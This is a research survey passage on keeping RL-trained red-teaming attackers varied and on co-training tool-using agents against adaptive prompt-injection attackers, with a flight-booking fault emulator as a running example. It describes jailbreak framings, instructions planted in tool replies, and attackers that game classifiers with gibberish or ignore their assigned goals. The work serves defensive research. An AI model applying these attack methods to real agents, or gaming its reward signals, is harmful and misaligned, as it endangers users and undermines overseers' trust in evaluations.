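Narrow attacks are probably not the whole explanation for AdvGRPO's weakness on DAN, because Self-RedTeam's more varied attacker did not produce a clearly more robust defender. Liu and colleagues report an attack success rate of 22.2% on DAN for their 7-billion-parameter Self-RedTeam defender, little better than AdvGRPO's 24.0%. The comparison by Bullwinkel and colleagues uses Paulus and colleagues' figure for Self-RedTeam, which is much worse, at 36.6%.

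### From jailbreaks to tool faults

Attack diversity retention would be a poor measure for emulators because a faulty tool reply, unlike a jailbreak, has to look like something the tool would return. A stale fare differs from a current one only in price and date, so an encoder would place the two replies very close together, even though only the stale one calls for a second search. It would place two differently worded timeout messages further apart, even though the agent should treat them the same way. Counting effective fault types avoids both problems, and it is easier than sorting jailbreaks by strategy because a developer can list most of the fault types in advance.

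Narrowing would also take a different form in a tool emulator. The attackers in these experiments converged mainly on a framing, the story they wrapped around a request. A fault such as a timeout has no story, so an emulator would more likely settle on one type of fault, one tool to break, or one moment in the task.

A tight format gives little protection against this narrowing, and training could favor one fault more strongly than it favored one opening in Tava's runs, where the most common opening had an advantage of 5 to 16 percentage points. The agents that Mazumder and Lia tested handled injected instructions 58 percentage points more often than silently empty results. Even a gap half that size would favor silently empty results much more than Tava's reward favored any opening.

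Some features of tool use work against narrowing. An empty result is plausible from a search tool but makes little sense from a payment tool, so an emulator that covers many tools has to keep using several faults. Training on many different tasks may also help. Self-RedTeam drew on far more requests than Tava did, though neither project varied that number separately. The problems with judging and length should also be smaller, because a program can check whether the agent booked the right flight and the reply format largely fixes the length.

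The effect of a learning agent is the hardest to predict. Tava's defender only had to learn refusal, which works against every attack. A tool-using agent needs different repairs for different faults, and learning to check dates doesn't teach it to switch tools during an outage. Once the agent can handle stale fares, the emulator can exploit other weaknesses, so co-training could keep changing the dominant fault even if each stage is narrow. A frozen agent never gives the emulator a reason to change faults. In both Tava's and Liu and colleagues' experiments, the attacker with a fixed opponent was narrower than the one with a learning opponent for at least part of training, and that result is the most likely to hold for emulators.

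The timing won't transfer directly to emulators. Tava's attacker had written about 15,000 attacks by the time its retention fell below 0.75 against the frozen defender, and each attack needed only one answer from a small chatbot to earn a reward. An emulator needs a whole agent run, so a developer with a modest budget may stop training before the emulator has narrowed that far.

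## Experiments on keeping a trained attacker varied

Tava examined why trained attackers lose variety, and the best-supported explanation was a reward that depends only on success. Most remedies researchers have tried therefore change what the attacker is rewarded for. Some reduce attack success very little and others reduce it a lot, and the variety they produce is sometimes only new wording.

### Rewarding novelty

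Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, borrowed an idea from robots and game-playing programs that explore by seeking out what they haven't seen before. The reward for an attack x is

R(x) = s(x) − β log(π(x)/π₀(x)) − λ₀ log π(x) + λ₁N₁(x) + λ₂N₂(x)

where s(x) is a classifier's score for how toxic the target's answer is. The β term is the usual KL penalty, and the λ₀ term is an entropy bonus, which favors attacks that the attacker currently finds improbable. N₁ falls as the attack's wording overlaps more with attacks from earlier in training, and N₂ falls as its meaning gets closer to theirs. An attack therefore loses value each time the attacker repeats it.

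The attacker was a GPT-2 model with 137 million parameters. Against another GPT-2 that continued movie reviews, it succeeded about as often as an attacker trained with the plain reward, and its attacks were much more varied. Against two models that follow instructions, it also succeeded more often, perhaps because the search for novelty led it to attacks that didn't come up in plain training. Simpler adjustments worked less well. A stronger KL penalty increased variety but lowered success, a higher sampling temperature helped only a little, and the entropy bonus alone didn't reduce the overlap in wording.

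Seeking novelty can also lead an attacker to prompts whose answers the classifier misjudges. Hong and colleagues report 196 prompts that drew toxic answers from a safety-trained Llama 2 model. But the four examples they print are harmless questions that the model answered with confused refusals. One refusal denies that college football is a real activity. The classifier rated these four answers 51% to 94% likely to be toxic.

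The novelty reward also weakens as the history grows, a problem that Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) address in *DiveR-CT*. Suppose an attack has an average similarity of 0.10 to 10,000 earlier ones. After 100 exact copies of it are added to the history, the average rises only to 0.11, so the attacker can keep repeating it with little loss of reward. DiveR-CT compares each attack with only its 16 nearest neighbors in the history, so 16 copies are enough to raise the average similarity to 1.

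Its other change is to stop maximizing success. The attacker maximizes novelty, provided that its average success score stays above a threshold d:

maximize E[novelty] subject to E[s] ≥ d

A multiplier on the success score rises while the attacker is below the threshold and falls once it is above, so the trainer doesn't have to guess a weight in advance. Zhao and colleagues tuned the weights of the curiosity method to reach similar success rates, then compared the two methods. Semantic distance is how much attacks differ in meaning, on average. The Vendi score works like a count of distinct attacks in which attacks that are only somewhat different count partially.

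| Method | Attack success | Semantic distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward | 88.5% | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| Curiosity | 86.8% | 0.360 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, high threshold | 86.9% | 0.378 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity, lower weight on success | 44.4% | 0.355 | 0.083 |
| DiveR-CT, low threshold | 48.5% | 0.402 | 0.128 |

Most of the variety comes with a loss of less than two points of success. Lowering DiveR-CT's threshold loses another 38 points and adds little variety. However, the target was a small GPT-2 model with many weaknesses, and the attacker sent it 512,000 queries. An emulator trained on the same schedule would need half a million agent runs.

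A threshold would suit an emulator because a developer can choose a failure rate more easily than a KL coefficient. For the four flight-search faults, the most even mixture that makes the agent fail half the time is 8% rate-limit errors, 12% truncated lists, 31% week-old fares and 49% empty results, or 3.2 effective fault types. The KL penalty with β = 0.1 gave 2.8 types and a failure rate of 52%. A threshold reduces the share of impossible faults, such as a permanent outage, but doesn't remove them. With the outage added, an even split of all five faults already exceeds the threshold, so the outage gets 20% of the replies, compared with 74% under the plain failure reward.

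The curiosity method has done worse outside its original setup. Zhao and colleagues kept Hong and colleagues' models and settings. Kwon and colleagues ran the method on different models, as did Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*.

| Comparison by | Success, plain reward | Success, curiosity | Variety, plain reward | Variety, curiosity |
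|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 88.5% | 86.8% | 0.031 (distance) | 0.360 |
| Beutel and colleagues | 96% | 69% | 0.02 (distance) | 0.08 |
| Kwon and colleagues | 91.7% | 36.8% | 3 clusters | 4 clusters |

The 69% that Beutel and colleagues report has a spread of 42 points across three runs. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the novelty weights may need tuning for each model, which probably explains much of the difference. A developer who adds a novelty bonus with weights from a published paper could easily make the attacker less successful and gain almost nothing.

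During co-training, an agent that learned to handle timeouts early may have forgotten how by the end, but a novelty bonus discourages the emulator from returning to them. To address this, the bonus could stop counting old replies after a while, or the trainer could bring back earlier versions of the emulator.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

In 2024, Lee, Kim and colleagues trained an attacker to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward, using a method called a GFlowNet. For an attack y with reward R(y), the loss is

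L(y) = (log Z + log π(y) − log R(y))²

The loss is zero for every attack when π(y) = R(y)/Z, where Z is the sum of the rewards for all possible texts. Nobody can compute that sum, so training has to estimate Z along with the attacker's weights.

A bad estimate of the sum of the failure rates makes training unstable. In the four-fault example, the sum is 1.6. If the current estimate is 0.8, the loss sets every fault's target at twice its correct probability, and the emulator can't match these targets because they add up to 2. Each update then raises the probability of whichever replies the emulator has just sampled. Over many fresh samples these effects cancel out, but in a small batch they favor replies that are already common.

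Kwon and colleagues' Stable-GFlowNet removes Z by comparing attacks in pairs:

L(y₁, y₂) = (log π(y₁)/π(y₂) − log R(y₁)/R(y₂))²

The empty result has a failure rate of 0.6 and the week-old fare 0.5, so the emulator should return the empty result 1.2 times as often, whatever Z is. Two filters deal with unreliable rewards. One ignores pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, since the difference may be noise. The other excludes gibberish by giving no reward to attacks whose least likely words are too improbable.

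Kwon and colleagues drew 1,024 attacks from each method, using models with 1.5 billion parameters as attacker and target. They then counted the clusters that the successful attacks formed in an embedding space. Rainbow Teaming keeps an archive of attacks sorted by style and topic and prompts a frozen model to vary them. PPO is the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies.

| Method | Weights | Attack success | Clusters |
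|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | Fixed | 2.5% | 21 |
| Rainbow Teaming | Fixed | 66.1% | 33 |
| PPO | Trained | 91.7% | 3 |
| Original GFlowNet | Trained | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | Trained | 92.6% | 134 |

Stable-GFlowNet succeeded at least as often as PPO and found far more kinds of attack. But the prompted methods found more variety than their success rates suggest. With only examples in the prompt, the attacker succeeded about 26 times, and those successes fell into 21 clusters. Rainbow Teaming found more clusters than PPO and the original GFlowNet. The 1,024 attempts exclude those the trained attackers made during training, so the table doesn't show which method finds more for the same number of queries.

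The pairwise loss accounts for only part of the improvement, even though the method is named after it. With the original loss and a KL-style term in the reward, the attacker found 14 clusters. Replacing that term with the gibberish filter raised the count to 67, switching to the pairwise loss raised it to 108, and ignoring near-equal pairs raised it to 121. Without the KL-style term or a filter, the attacker found no successful attacks with either loss because it exploited the classifier with gibberish.

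Varied attacks also made better training data. For each method, Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the target to refuse that method's attacks. The copy trained on the original GFlowNet's attacks failed against 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks, while the copy trained on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks failed against only 0.03% of the original's. Zhao and colleagues also found that training on DiveR-CT's attacks made a target more robust than training on attacks from the curiosity-driven method. In both experiments the target learned only to refuse, so the results don't show how much variety would help an agent that has to learn several repairs.

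A toxicity classifier returns a number between 0 and 1, but an agent facing a tool fault either fails or doesn't, so the reward can be 0, and the logarithm of 0 is undefined. Kwon and colleagues suggest adding a small constant ε to the reward. If the emulator learns from single agent runs, training then matches the average logarithm of the reward, and the share of a fault with failure rate r becomes roughly proportional to ε^(1−r). With ε = 0.01, the empty result gets 49% of the replies, and with ε = 0.0001 it gets 67%. True proportional sampling would give it 37.5%. So ε, which was meant only to keep the logarithm defined, also controls variety, much as β does. Averaging several agent runs for each reply before taking the logarithm would reduce the problem but multiply the number of runs needed.

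### Prompting for goals and training for execution

Beutel and colleagues first prompt a model to write a long list of goals for the attacker, each with its own yes-or-no question for judging success. They then use reinforcement learning to train an attacker to achieve whichever goal it receives. Prompted models are good at listing varied ideas, and it doesn't matter that their own attacks rarely work, because the trained model carries out the attacks.

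The attacker makes several attempts at each goal and can see its earlier ones. Its reward is a product:

R = success × similarity to an example × difference from earlier attempts × brevity

The similarity term applies only to the first attempt and keeps it close to an example of the goal. The difference term applies to later attempts and equals 1 minus the similarity to the most similar earlier attempt. One version removes the part of each embedding that reflects the goal, so that only differences in style count. Because the terms are multiplied, a high score on one can't make up for a very low score on another.

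One of the two tests used instructions planted in tool output, so it is the closest of these experiments to a tool emulator. GPT-4 Turbo was the target. The attacker trained on web pages that the target had browsed and was then tested on 1,102 new goals, with its instructions placed in the output of function calls. The goals were harmless, such as making the target include a certain phrase.

| Attacker | Success | Distance between attacks | Distance in style |
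|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example | 2% | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Trained, one attempt per goal | 32% | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Trained, several attempts | 42% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Trained, several attempts, style reward | 35% | 0.20 | 0.62 |

Training raised the success rate from almost zero to between 32% and 42% and hardly changed the overall distance between attacks. Part of that distance comes from the list, because attacks that ask for different things use different words. Attacks became less varied in style in every trained version. With the style reward, some of that variety returned and success was about seven percentage points lower, but the runs varied enough that neither difference is certain.

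The other test, on jailbreaks, shows how the division can fail. The success term averaged two scores, one for the assigned goal and one from a general classifier of unsafe text. An attacker could therefore ignore its goal and still get half of the success term, and most did. The versions with several attempts achieved the assigned goal only 3% of the time, although the general classifier counted 79% to 86% of their attacks as successes.

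For the flight agent, a prompted model could write a list like this one, and a program could check each reply and each agent error.

| Assigned fault | The reply must leave this way out | Agent error that earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Week-old fare | A second search returns the current price | Pays more than €200 |
| Truncated flight list | The next page contains a suitable flight | Tells the user that no flight fits |
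| Empty result | The same query works on a retry | Gives up without a retry |
| Payment timeout | A status query shows that the payment went through | Pays twice |

Before each run, the developer draws a fault at random, and the trained emulator decides when to use it and what the reply contains. It might return the week-old fare on the first search, or wait until the user has agreed to a flight. The emulator earns no reward if the reply doesn't contain the assigned fault, if the agent could not have recovered from it, or if the agent makes some other error. Without these conditions, an emulator assigned a payment timeout could return a permanent outage instead, as the jailbreak attacker ignored its goals.

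Because the developer draws the fault type, training can't change how often each type appears, and the emulator's outputs can only become less varied within a type. But this wastes runs when the agent always recovers from a fault, such as empty results, because the emulator learns nothing from any group of outputs for that fault. The developer could assign such faults less often, but should still assign them occasionally in case the agent forgets how to handle them.

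Training may also help the emulator less than it helped the attacker. The attacker's planted instructions had to persuade the target, and GPT-4 Turbo usually ignored those written by a prompted model. The emulator only has to return wrong information, such as a week-old fare, which a prompted model can write without training. The obvious control is therefore a prompted emulator that draws from the same list.

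### When a diversity term fails

Two papers from 2026 report less success. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues also give the attacker a varied list of prompts, each combining a goal, a specific example of it and a way to disguise the request. GRPO training raised the average success rate from 34% to 85% on goals used in training, and from 21% to 29% on goals left out. Successful attacks became slightly less varied on average.

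They then added a reward for producing attacks unlike a set from the untrained model. With Qwen3-8B as the target, the attacker did slightly worse on familiar goals but better on unfamiliar ones, and its attacks were more varied than the untrained model's. With Gemma-3-12B as the target and longer training, the same reward made training collapse, and the attacker rarely succeeded even on familiar goals. Each result comes from a single run.

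The collapse may be partly due to the design of the bonus, which compares each attack with a fixed set of old attacks and never with the attacker's other new ones. An attacker that always writes the same unusual text could therefore earn the full bonus. The weighting may also have contributed. The bonus counts as much as the reward for success, which the paper gives as 1.0 in one place and 0.2 in another for the run that collapsed. At 0.2, the bonus could easily outweigh success. But the run that worked also used 0.2, so the weighting can't be the whole explanation.

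Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to keep the attacker varied by preventing its token entropy from falling. One method adds an entropy bonus to the first five tokens, which usually set the attack's framing. The other, OPEFO, rescales the updates to keep entropy roughly stable.

| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
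| Overlap in wording (Self-BLEU) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus improved both measures of variety but lowered the attacker's success rate by ten points. When Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks, they found that documentaries, screenplays and training courses had replaced the thriller novel, but every attack still hid the request inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario. Raising the bonus's maximum strength from 0.1 to 0.15 made the attacker incoherent.

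An entropy bonus would probably help even less with a tool emulator. A reply about flights contains many details that can vary freely, such as flight numbers, departure times and prices. The emulator could earn the bonus by randomizing these details while repeating the same attack, such as returning a week-old fare.

### What to count

Embedding distance has a milder form of token entropy's weakness. Beutel and colleagues found that attacks from the curiosity method looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite seemingly high diversity scores. Tava's measure, attack diversity retention, also depends on embeddings. Kwon and colleagues' cluster count is harder to inflate with small changes in wording, but each cluster is still a region of embedding space, and the count depends on how similar two attacks must be to share a cluster.

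An attacker also tends to look best on the measure it trains on. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded distance from the whole history instead of the 16 nearest neighbors, average distance rose from 0.391 to 0.411, but scores on their three other measures of variety fell. Evaluations of an emulator should therefore use a measure that was not part of its reward.

A few of these experiments come closer to counting distinct failures of the target. Beutel and colleagues check whether each attack achieved its own goal, and this check revealed that the jailbreak attackers were ignoring their goals. Padmakumar and colleagues report success separately for each goal, which shows whether a high average comes from a few easy goals. Hong and colleagues tested an earlier method that rewards variety in the target's answers and found that it didn't make the attacks varied. An evaluation therefore needs to measure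 variety in attacks and variety in failures separately.

For tool faults, a developer can directly count the types of fault, the points in the task where they occur, and the errors the agent makes. The log of tool calls shows the fault types and when they occur. The developer can identify the agent's errors by comparing its actions with the task, for example by checking the amount it paid against the user's limit. A failure should count only if it disappears when the same run gets a clean tool reply instead.

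Suppose an emulator causes 100 such failures:

| Fault | When | Agent error | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week-old fare | First search | Pays too much | 50 |
| Week-old fare | After the user picks a flight | Pays too much | 25 |
| Empty result | First search | Says no flight exists | 25 |

The formula for effective numbers gives 2.8 combinations but only 1.8 agent errors. For training, the number of errors probably matters more. If ten faults all lead the agent to pay without checking the price, the agent learns only one repair from them, however different the replies look. A single fault can also cause several errors. For example, an agent that receives an empty result might give up, invent a flight or book the wrong date.

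These counts depend on how finely the developer divides the categories, so she should fix the categories before training and use the same ones for every emulator. She should also compare equal numbers of failures from each emulator, because a larger sample tends to include more rare combinations. Alongside the counts, she should report how often each emulator makes the agent fail, because an emulator's replies can stay varied simply because it rarely succeeds.

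## Agent-training experiments that compare fixed and trained adversaries

A varied attacker is worth building only if the agents that train against it become more robust. Most of the evidence so far concerns the attackers themselves, or chatbots trained only to refuse. A few recent experiments train tool-calling agents and compare an adversary that keeps learning with a fixed one.

### Freezing the attacker

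AgentSafeEvo offers the cleanest comparison of fixed and trained adversaries. Wang and colleagues start each round with a seed that specifies a scenario, an intent and a set of tools. The attacker writes five versions of a task from the seed, and the agent attempts each version eight times. GRPO uses these 40 runs to update both models. It compares the five versions with one another to update the attacker, and the eight attempts at each version to update the agent.

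In the frozen condition, the attacker still writes new tasks from every seed, but its weights never change. Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned it beforehand, because the untrained model couldn't reliably write valid adversarial tasks. The frozen attacker is therefore a tougher baseline than the same model with only a prompt, but not necessarily tougher than a much larger prompted model.

The table compares the agents on two safety tests and two tests of ordinary competence. The safety tests are Agent-SafetyBench, which has 2,000 cases in 349 interactive environments, and MCP Security Bench, which contains attacks delivered through tool names, parameters and replies. The competence tests are ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and ToolHop, a set of questions that require a chain of tool calls.

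| Test | Untrained agent | Frozen attacker | Co-training | Co-training, weighted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench, attack success | 49.1% | 31.0% | 22.9% | 17.8% |
| MCP Security Bench, attack success | 60.4% | 38.6% | 32.9% | 31.3% |
| ALFWorld, tasks completed | 30.3% | 30.9% | 36.7% | 43.7% |
| ToolHop, correct answers | 21.8% | 39.4% | 40.1% | 48.0% |

Comparing the second and third columns of results isolates the effect of updating the attacker, since neither condition uses weighting. Updating it lowers attack success by eight points on Agent-SafetyBench and six on MCP Security Bench. Training against the frozen attacker had already produced about 70% of the total improvement on the first benchmark and 80% on the second, so a developer without the resources to train the attacker would still have gotten most of the benefit.

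The gains in competence are less certain. ALFWorld has 109 tasks, so the difference of 5.8 points is about six tasks. On ToolHop, updating the attacker made almost no difference. The results are averages over three runs, but the spread on Agent-SafetyBench is only about 0.3 points. This suggests that Wang and colleagues repeated the evaluation and not the training.

The benefit of training the attacker also depended on the source of the threat. On AgentHarm, which tests explicitly harmful user requests, the harm score fell from 30.0 with the frozen attacker to 6.5 with the full method. AgentDojo, the test that most resembles a tool emulator, plants instructions in tool replies. There, attack success barely changed, from 6.7% with the frozen attacker to 6.2% with the full method, but the share of user tasks completed under attack rose from 61.4% to 66.5%.

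### Weighting tasks the agent can learn from

To favor tasks on which the agent's results vary, AgentSafeEvo gives each version a weight:

w = 1 + 0.5 (σ − σ̄) / max |σ′ − σ̄|

Here σ is the standard deviation of the agent's eight rewards on that version, and σ̄ is the average of σ over the five versions. The denominator is the largest distance between any version's σ and σ̄. The weight multiplies the advantages of both the attacker and the agent. If the five standard deviations are 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the weights are 0.67, 0.67, 0.94, 1.22 and 1.50.

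An impossible task has a standard deviation of 0, so its weight here is 0.67. A weight can't fall below 0.5 or turn a positive advantage negative, so if the impossible version earns the attacker the highest reward of the five, the update still makes that version more likely, though by less than it would without the weighting. The regret reward and the bell-shaped reward remove the incentive to make tasks impossible, which this weighting only weakens.

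Wang and colleagues also tried applying the weights to one side only.

| Weights apply to | Agent-SafetyBench, attack success | MCP Security Bench, attack success | ALFWorld, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 22.9% | 32.9% | 36.7% |
| Attacker only | 14.1% | 28.5% | 29.1% |
| Agent only | 15.5% | 34.9% | 34.3% |
| Both sides | 17.8% | 31.3% | 43.7% |

All four versions of co-training had lower attack success than the frozen-attacker condition on both safety tests, which is fairly convincing evidence that updating the attacker improves safety. But on ALFWorld, the four versions range from 29.1% to 43.7%, and the frozen-attacker condition falls inside that range. Wang and colleagues conclude that sharing weights helps coordinate the two sides, but chance differences between training runs could produce a similar pattern.

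Wang and colleagues trained the attacker without a KL penalty, so the theory predicts that its attacks will become less varied. They don't measure this. The seeds probably limited the loss of variety, because each one fixes the attack's intent in advance, much as Beutel and colleagues' attacker received its goals from a list.

### Attacks that respond to the agent

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker respond during the task, whereas AgentSafeEvo's attacker finishes writing before the agent acts. The tools are working programs in seven simulated settings, such as banking, travel and shopping. Some tool replies contain a slot where the attacker can insert text. If the agent ignores the first insertion, the attacker sees what the agent did next and can try something else at the next slot. The attacker and agent start from the same 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model.

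Programs check separately whether the attack achieved its goal and whether the agent completed the user's task. The attacker earns 1 if its goal is met. Otherwise it earns at most 0.05, for correctly formatted output. The agent's rewards are:

| Outcome | Agent's reward |
|---|---|
| Attack fails, task completed | 1 |
| Attack fails, task not completed | −0.2 |
| Attack succeeds | −1 |

The attacker gains nothing by merely stopping the agent from finishing, so it has no incentive to make tasks impossible. An emulator of ordinary faults would lack this protection. When an outage makes a booking fail, there is no separate malicious goal, so the developer would again have to decide which failures should count.

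One agent learned only from four fixed attack templates. Two others trained against an attacker that was also learning, one against its latest version and one against a mixture of its current and past versions. The final agent also imitated successful runs by stronger models. Safe completion means the agent finished the task and the attack failed.

| Agent | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | Safe completion under adaptive attack |
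|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 13.1% | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Trained on fixed templates | 5.0% | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Co-trained, latest opponents | 4.6% | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Co-trained, past opponents too | 4.4% | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| Same, then imitation | 0.4% | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Co-training against the latest opponents reduced adaptive attack success by only three points compared with fixed templates, though it raised safe completion by six. Even that comparison is biased toward co-training, because the attacker in the adaptive test came from the co-training run with past opponents. The agent from that run had trained against closely related attackers, while the agent trained on templates had not trained against anything similar.

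The agents also trained for different numbers of steps. Zhang and colleagues chose checkpoints by training reward, which led them to use step 240 for the agent trained on templates and steps 550 and 430 for the two co-trained agents. On the fixed attacks, the three agents' results differ by at most one case out of 168. This mildly favors co-training, because templates made up only a tenth of the attacked episodes in the co-trained agents' schedule.

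The choice of algorithm mattered at least as much as the choice of attacker. These agents were trained with PPO. When Zhang and colleagues used GRPO on the same templates, adaptive attacks succeeded 39.8% of the time, barely less often than against the untrained agent. The GRPO checkpoint came from step 50, so shorter training may explain part of the nine-point gap with PPO. Researchers who change both the adversary and the algorithm could easily mistake the algorithm's effect for the adversary's.

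### Training against past opponents

Developers use historical opponents, which are saved earlier versions of the attacker or agent, to prevent the kind of cycling that occurs in the airline game. In ARLAS, a 2025 method for web agents, only the agent trains against historical opponents. Hashmi and colleagues report that it trains against all earlier versions of the attacker, and Zhang and colleagues explain that the attacker always faces the latest agent.

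CoER keeps past versions of both the attacker and the agent. Of the attacked training episodes, 40% pair the current attacker with the current agent, 25% pair a past attacker with the current agent, 25% pair the current attacker with a past agent, and 10% use a template. To separate the effects of past attackers and past agents, Zhang and colleagues ran each arrangement once, before any imitation. The last two columns count only runs in which the agent reached a reply the attacker could tamper with.

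| Past opponents for | Successful attacks in 1,187 cases | Safe completions | Attacker's success against untrained agent | Attacker's success against co-trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 338 | 614 | 57.4% | 27.4% |
| Agent, as in ARLAS | 332 | 619 | 58.2% | 27.7% |
| Attacker | 327 | 625 | 63.1% | 29.2% |
| Both sides | 313 | 642 | 65.7% | 29.8% |

The arrangement borrowed from ARLAS added only five safe completions. Using history on both sides added 28, or 2.4 percentage points, but that difference is too small to trust with one training run per arrangement. These results don't show how well ARLAS itself works, because it trains in different environments and keeps every earlier attacker, while CoER keeps four.

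History had its largest effect on the attacker, whose success rose by eight points against the untrained agent but by only two against the co-trained agent. This is probably because early versions of the agent resemble the untrained one. Without history, the attacker stops training against those versions and may forget how to beat them.

The way CoER chooses past opponents may also make them less effective at keeping the agent from forgetting. It saves a candidate every ten updates and scores each one by its average reward across the seven settings. Once there are enough candidates, it discards the lower-scoring half and favors the highest scorers among the rest. Suppose an early emulator relies on timeouts and the flight agent learns to handle them. That emulator's score drops and it leaves the pool, so the agent can later forget how to handle timeouts without facing an opponent that would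 reveal it. *COvolve* avoids this by never discarding an opponent.

Hashmi and colleagues store old attack texts instead of old attackers, and test the current agent on them to see which still work. This method would suit a tool emulator well because no old model has to stay in memory. A stored tool response, such as a week-old fare, remains a fair test as long as the developer also restores the conversation that led to it.

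### What imitation contributed

CoER's largest improvement came after co-training ended. Two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, attempted the training tasks while saved attackers tampered with the tool replies. Zhang and colleagues kept only runs that completed the task safely and passed further quality checks. They added some successful runs in which no attack was triggered, for a total of 5,760. The agent then learned to imitate these runs, and the success rate of adaptive attacks fell from 25.8% to 0.2%.

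The teachers were already hard to attack. In a similar test, attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded 0.4% of the time and attacks on DeepSeek V4 Pro 5.1%. Much of the final agent's robustness could therefore come from copying the teachers, regardless of which attacker produced the examples.

A controlled experiment helps separate these influences by varying whether the agent had been co-trained and whether the teachers faced fixed templates or co-trained attackers. The teachers, the number of examples and the number of updates stay the same.

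| Starting agent | Attacks on the teachers | Adaptive attack success | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Fixed templates | 15.0% | 59.0% |
| Untrained | Co-trained attackers | 6.0% | 67.0% |
| Co-trained | Fixed templates | 9.0% | 65.0% |
| Co-trained | Co-trained attackers | 0.25% | 75.4% |

The first row involves no trained attacker, yet its attack success rate is lower than the 25.8% that co-training achieved without imitation. A developer choosing between the two should probably choose the demonstrations. Co-training still improved results considerably when combined with them. With demonstrations from co-trained attackers, starting from the co-trained agent instead of the untrained one raised safe completion by 8.4 points. For an agent that was already co-trained, changing the source of the attacks raised safe completion by 10.4 points.

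It is hard to tell how much of this required a trained attacker, because the experiments lack two conditions. No version starts from the agent that trained on fixed templates, so some of the 8.4 points may come from reinforcement learning in general. No version exposes the teachers to prompted attackers that adapt, either. Zhang and colleagues had such attackers available, because they initialized their own attacker with 3,995 successful attack conversations written by DeepSeek V4 Pro and Seed2.0, another large model. The test attacker also comes from the co-training run, so the test favors agents that learned from that run's attacks.

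Results differ in tests with outside attacks. In AgentLAB's injection test, GPT-5.4 writes the attacks and can revise each failed attack once. InjecAgent's attacks are fixed, and its harder setting adds an instruction meant to override the agent's original ones.

| Agent | GPT-5.4's attacks | InjecAgent, harder setting |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.4% | 22.7% |
| Co-trained | 15.8% | 17.4% |
| Co-trained, then imitation | 14.1% | 2.0% |

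Imitation removed nearly all the successes of CoER's own attackers and most of InjecAgent's, but only 16 of the 150 successful attacks by GPT-5.4. Most of the improvement against GPT-5.4 came earlier, during co-training. Zhang and colleagues don't report how the agent trained on fixed templates does in this test, so the improvement may not have required an attacker that learns. The near-zero rate in the main test doesn't show how well the agent resists an unfamiliar, capable attacker.

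### Testing old attackers against new agents

During co-training, the current attacker's success rate is a poor measure of progress because it stays level whether both sides improve equally or neither improves. Researchers can address this with cross-play, in which they save attackers and agents at several points in training and test every saved attacker against every saved agent.

AgentSafeEvo shows why it is useful to test the final attacker against the untrained agent as well as the final one. Before co-training, the fine-tuned attacker succeeded 55.8% of the time against the untrained agent. After co-training, the final attacker succeeded 49.8% of the time against the final agent and 92.6% of the time against the untrained agent. Both sides had therefore become much stronger, which would not have been clear from the 55.8% and 49.8% figures alone.

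Wang and colleagues found no sign of cycling. On 100 seeds that neither side had trained on, each later attacker did better against every saved agent, and each later agent did better against every saved attacker. The attacker also improved against models it had not trained against, with its success rate rising from 43.7% to 80.7% against Llama 3.3 70B and from 12.3% to 22.5% against GPT-5. If the model that awarded the training rewards also scored these tests, part of the rise may reflect attacks that exploit that model's scoring mistakes.

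CoER's cross-play includes the most direct comparison of prompted and trained attackers in tool use. All three attackers below start from the same 9-billion-parameter model and face the untrained agent. The rates again count only runs that reached a reply the attacker could tamper with.

| Attacker | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Prompted only | 38.8% |
| After imitating successful attacks | 49.6% |
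| After co-training | 65.7% |

The prompted attacker had detailed instructions that listed the kinds of attack that had worked before. Training still added 27 points, 16 of them from reinforcement learning. But the instructions contained only general patterns and the history of the current run, and did not record which attacks had worked against this agent on other tasks.

Access to the history also helped attackers. In a separate test, a trained attacker that could make up to three insertions per run succeeded in 38.8% of cases with full feedback and 29.6% when it could see neither the agent's actions nor its own earlier attempts. Hiding only the agent's later actions lowered its success rate by two percentage points, and hiding only its earlier attempts lowered it by three. A prompted tool emulator benefits from the history without being trained.

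Once an agent is robust, a trained attacker can have too few successes to learn from. Zhang and colleagues froze the final CoER agent and continued to train an attacker against it. The attacker's success rate began at 0.36%, or about one success in 280 attempts, peaked at 0.59% and then fell. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 succeeded 14.1% of the time with no training against this agent. The tasks and attack goals differ, and GPT-5.4 is a much more capable model, so comparing the two rates doesn't measure the effect of training. The results do show that a failed attempt to train an attacker is weak evidence that an agent is safe, and that using a strong prompted model is a sensible way to look for the first successes.

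Continued co-training wasn't a substitute for imitation. When Zhang and colleagues continued reinforcement learning without the demonstrations, the six attackers in their cross-play still succeeded 15% to 31% of the time. The same attackers each succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against the final CoER agent.

### Training without a reward for failure

Training an attacker to make the agent fail gives it practice at producing training material and also makes its goal adversarial. Two experiments train the model that writes the agent's environment without rewarding it when the agent fails, so they give some idea of how much training can achieve without an adversarial goal.

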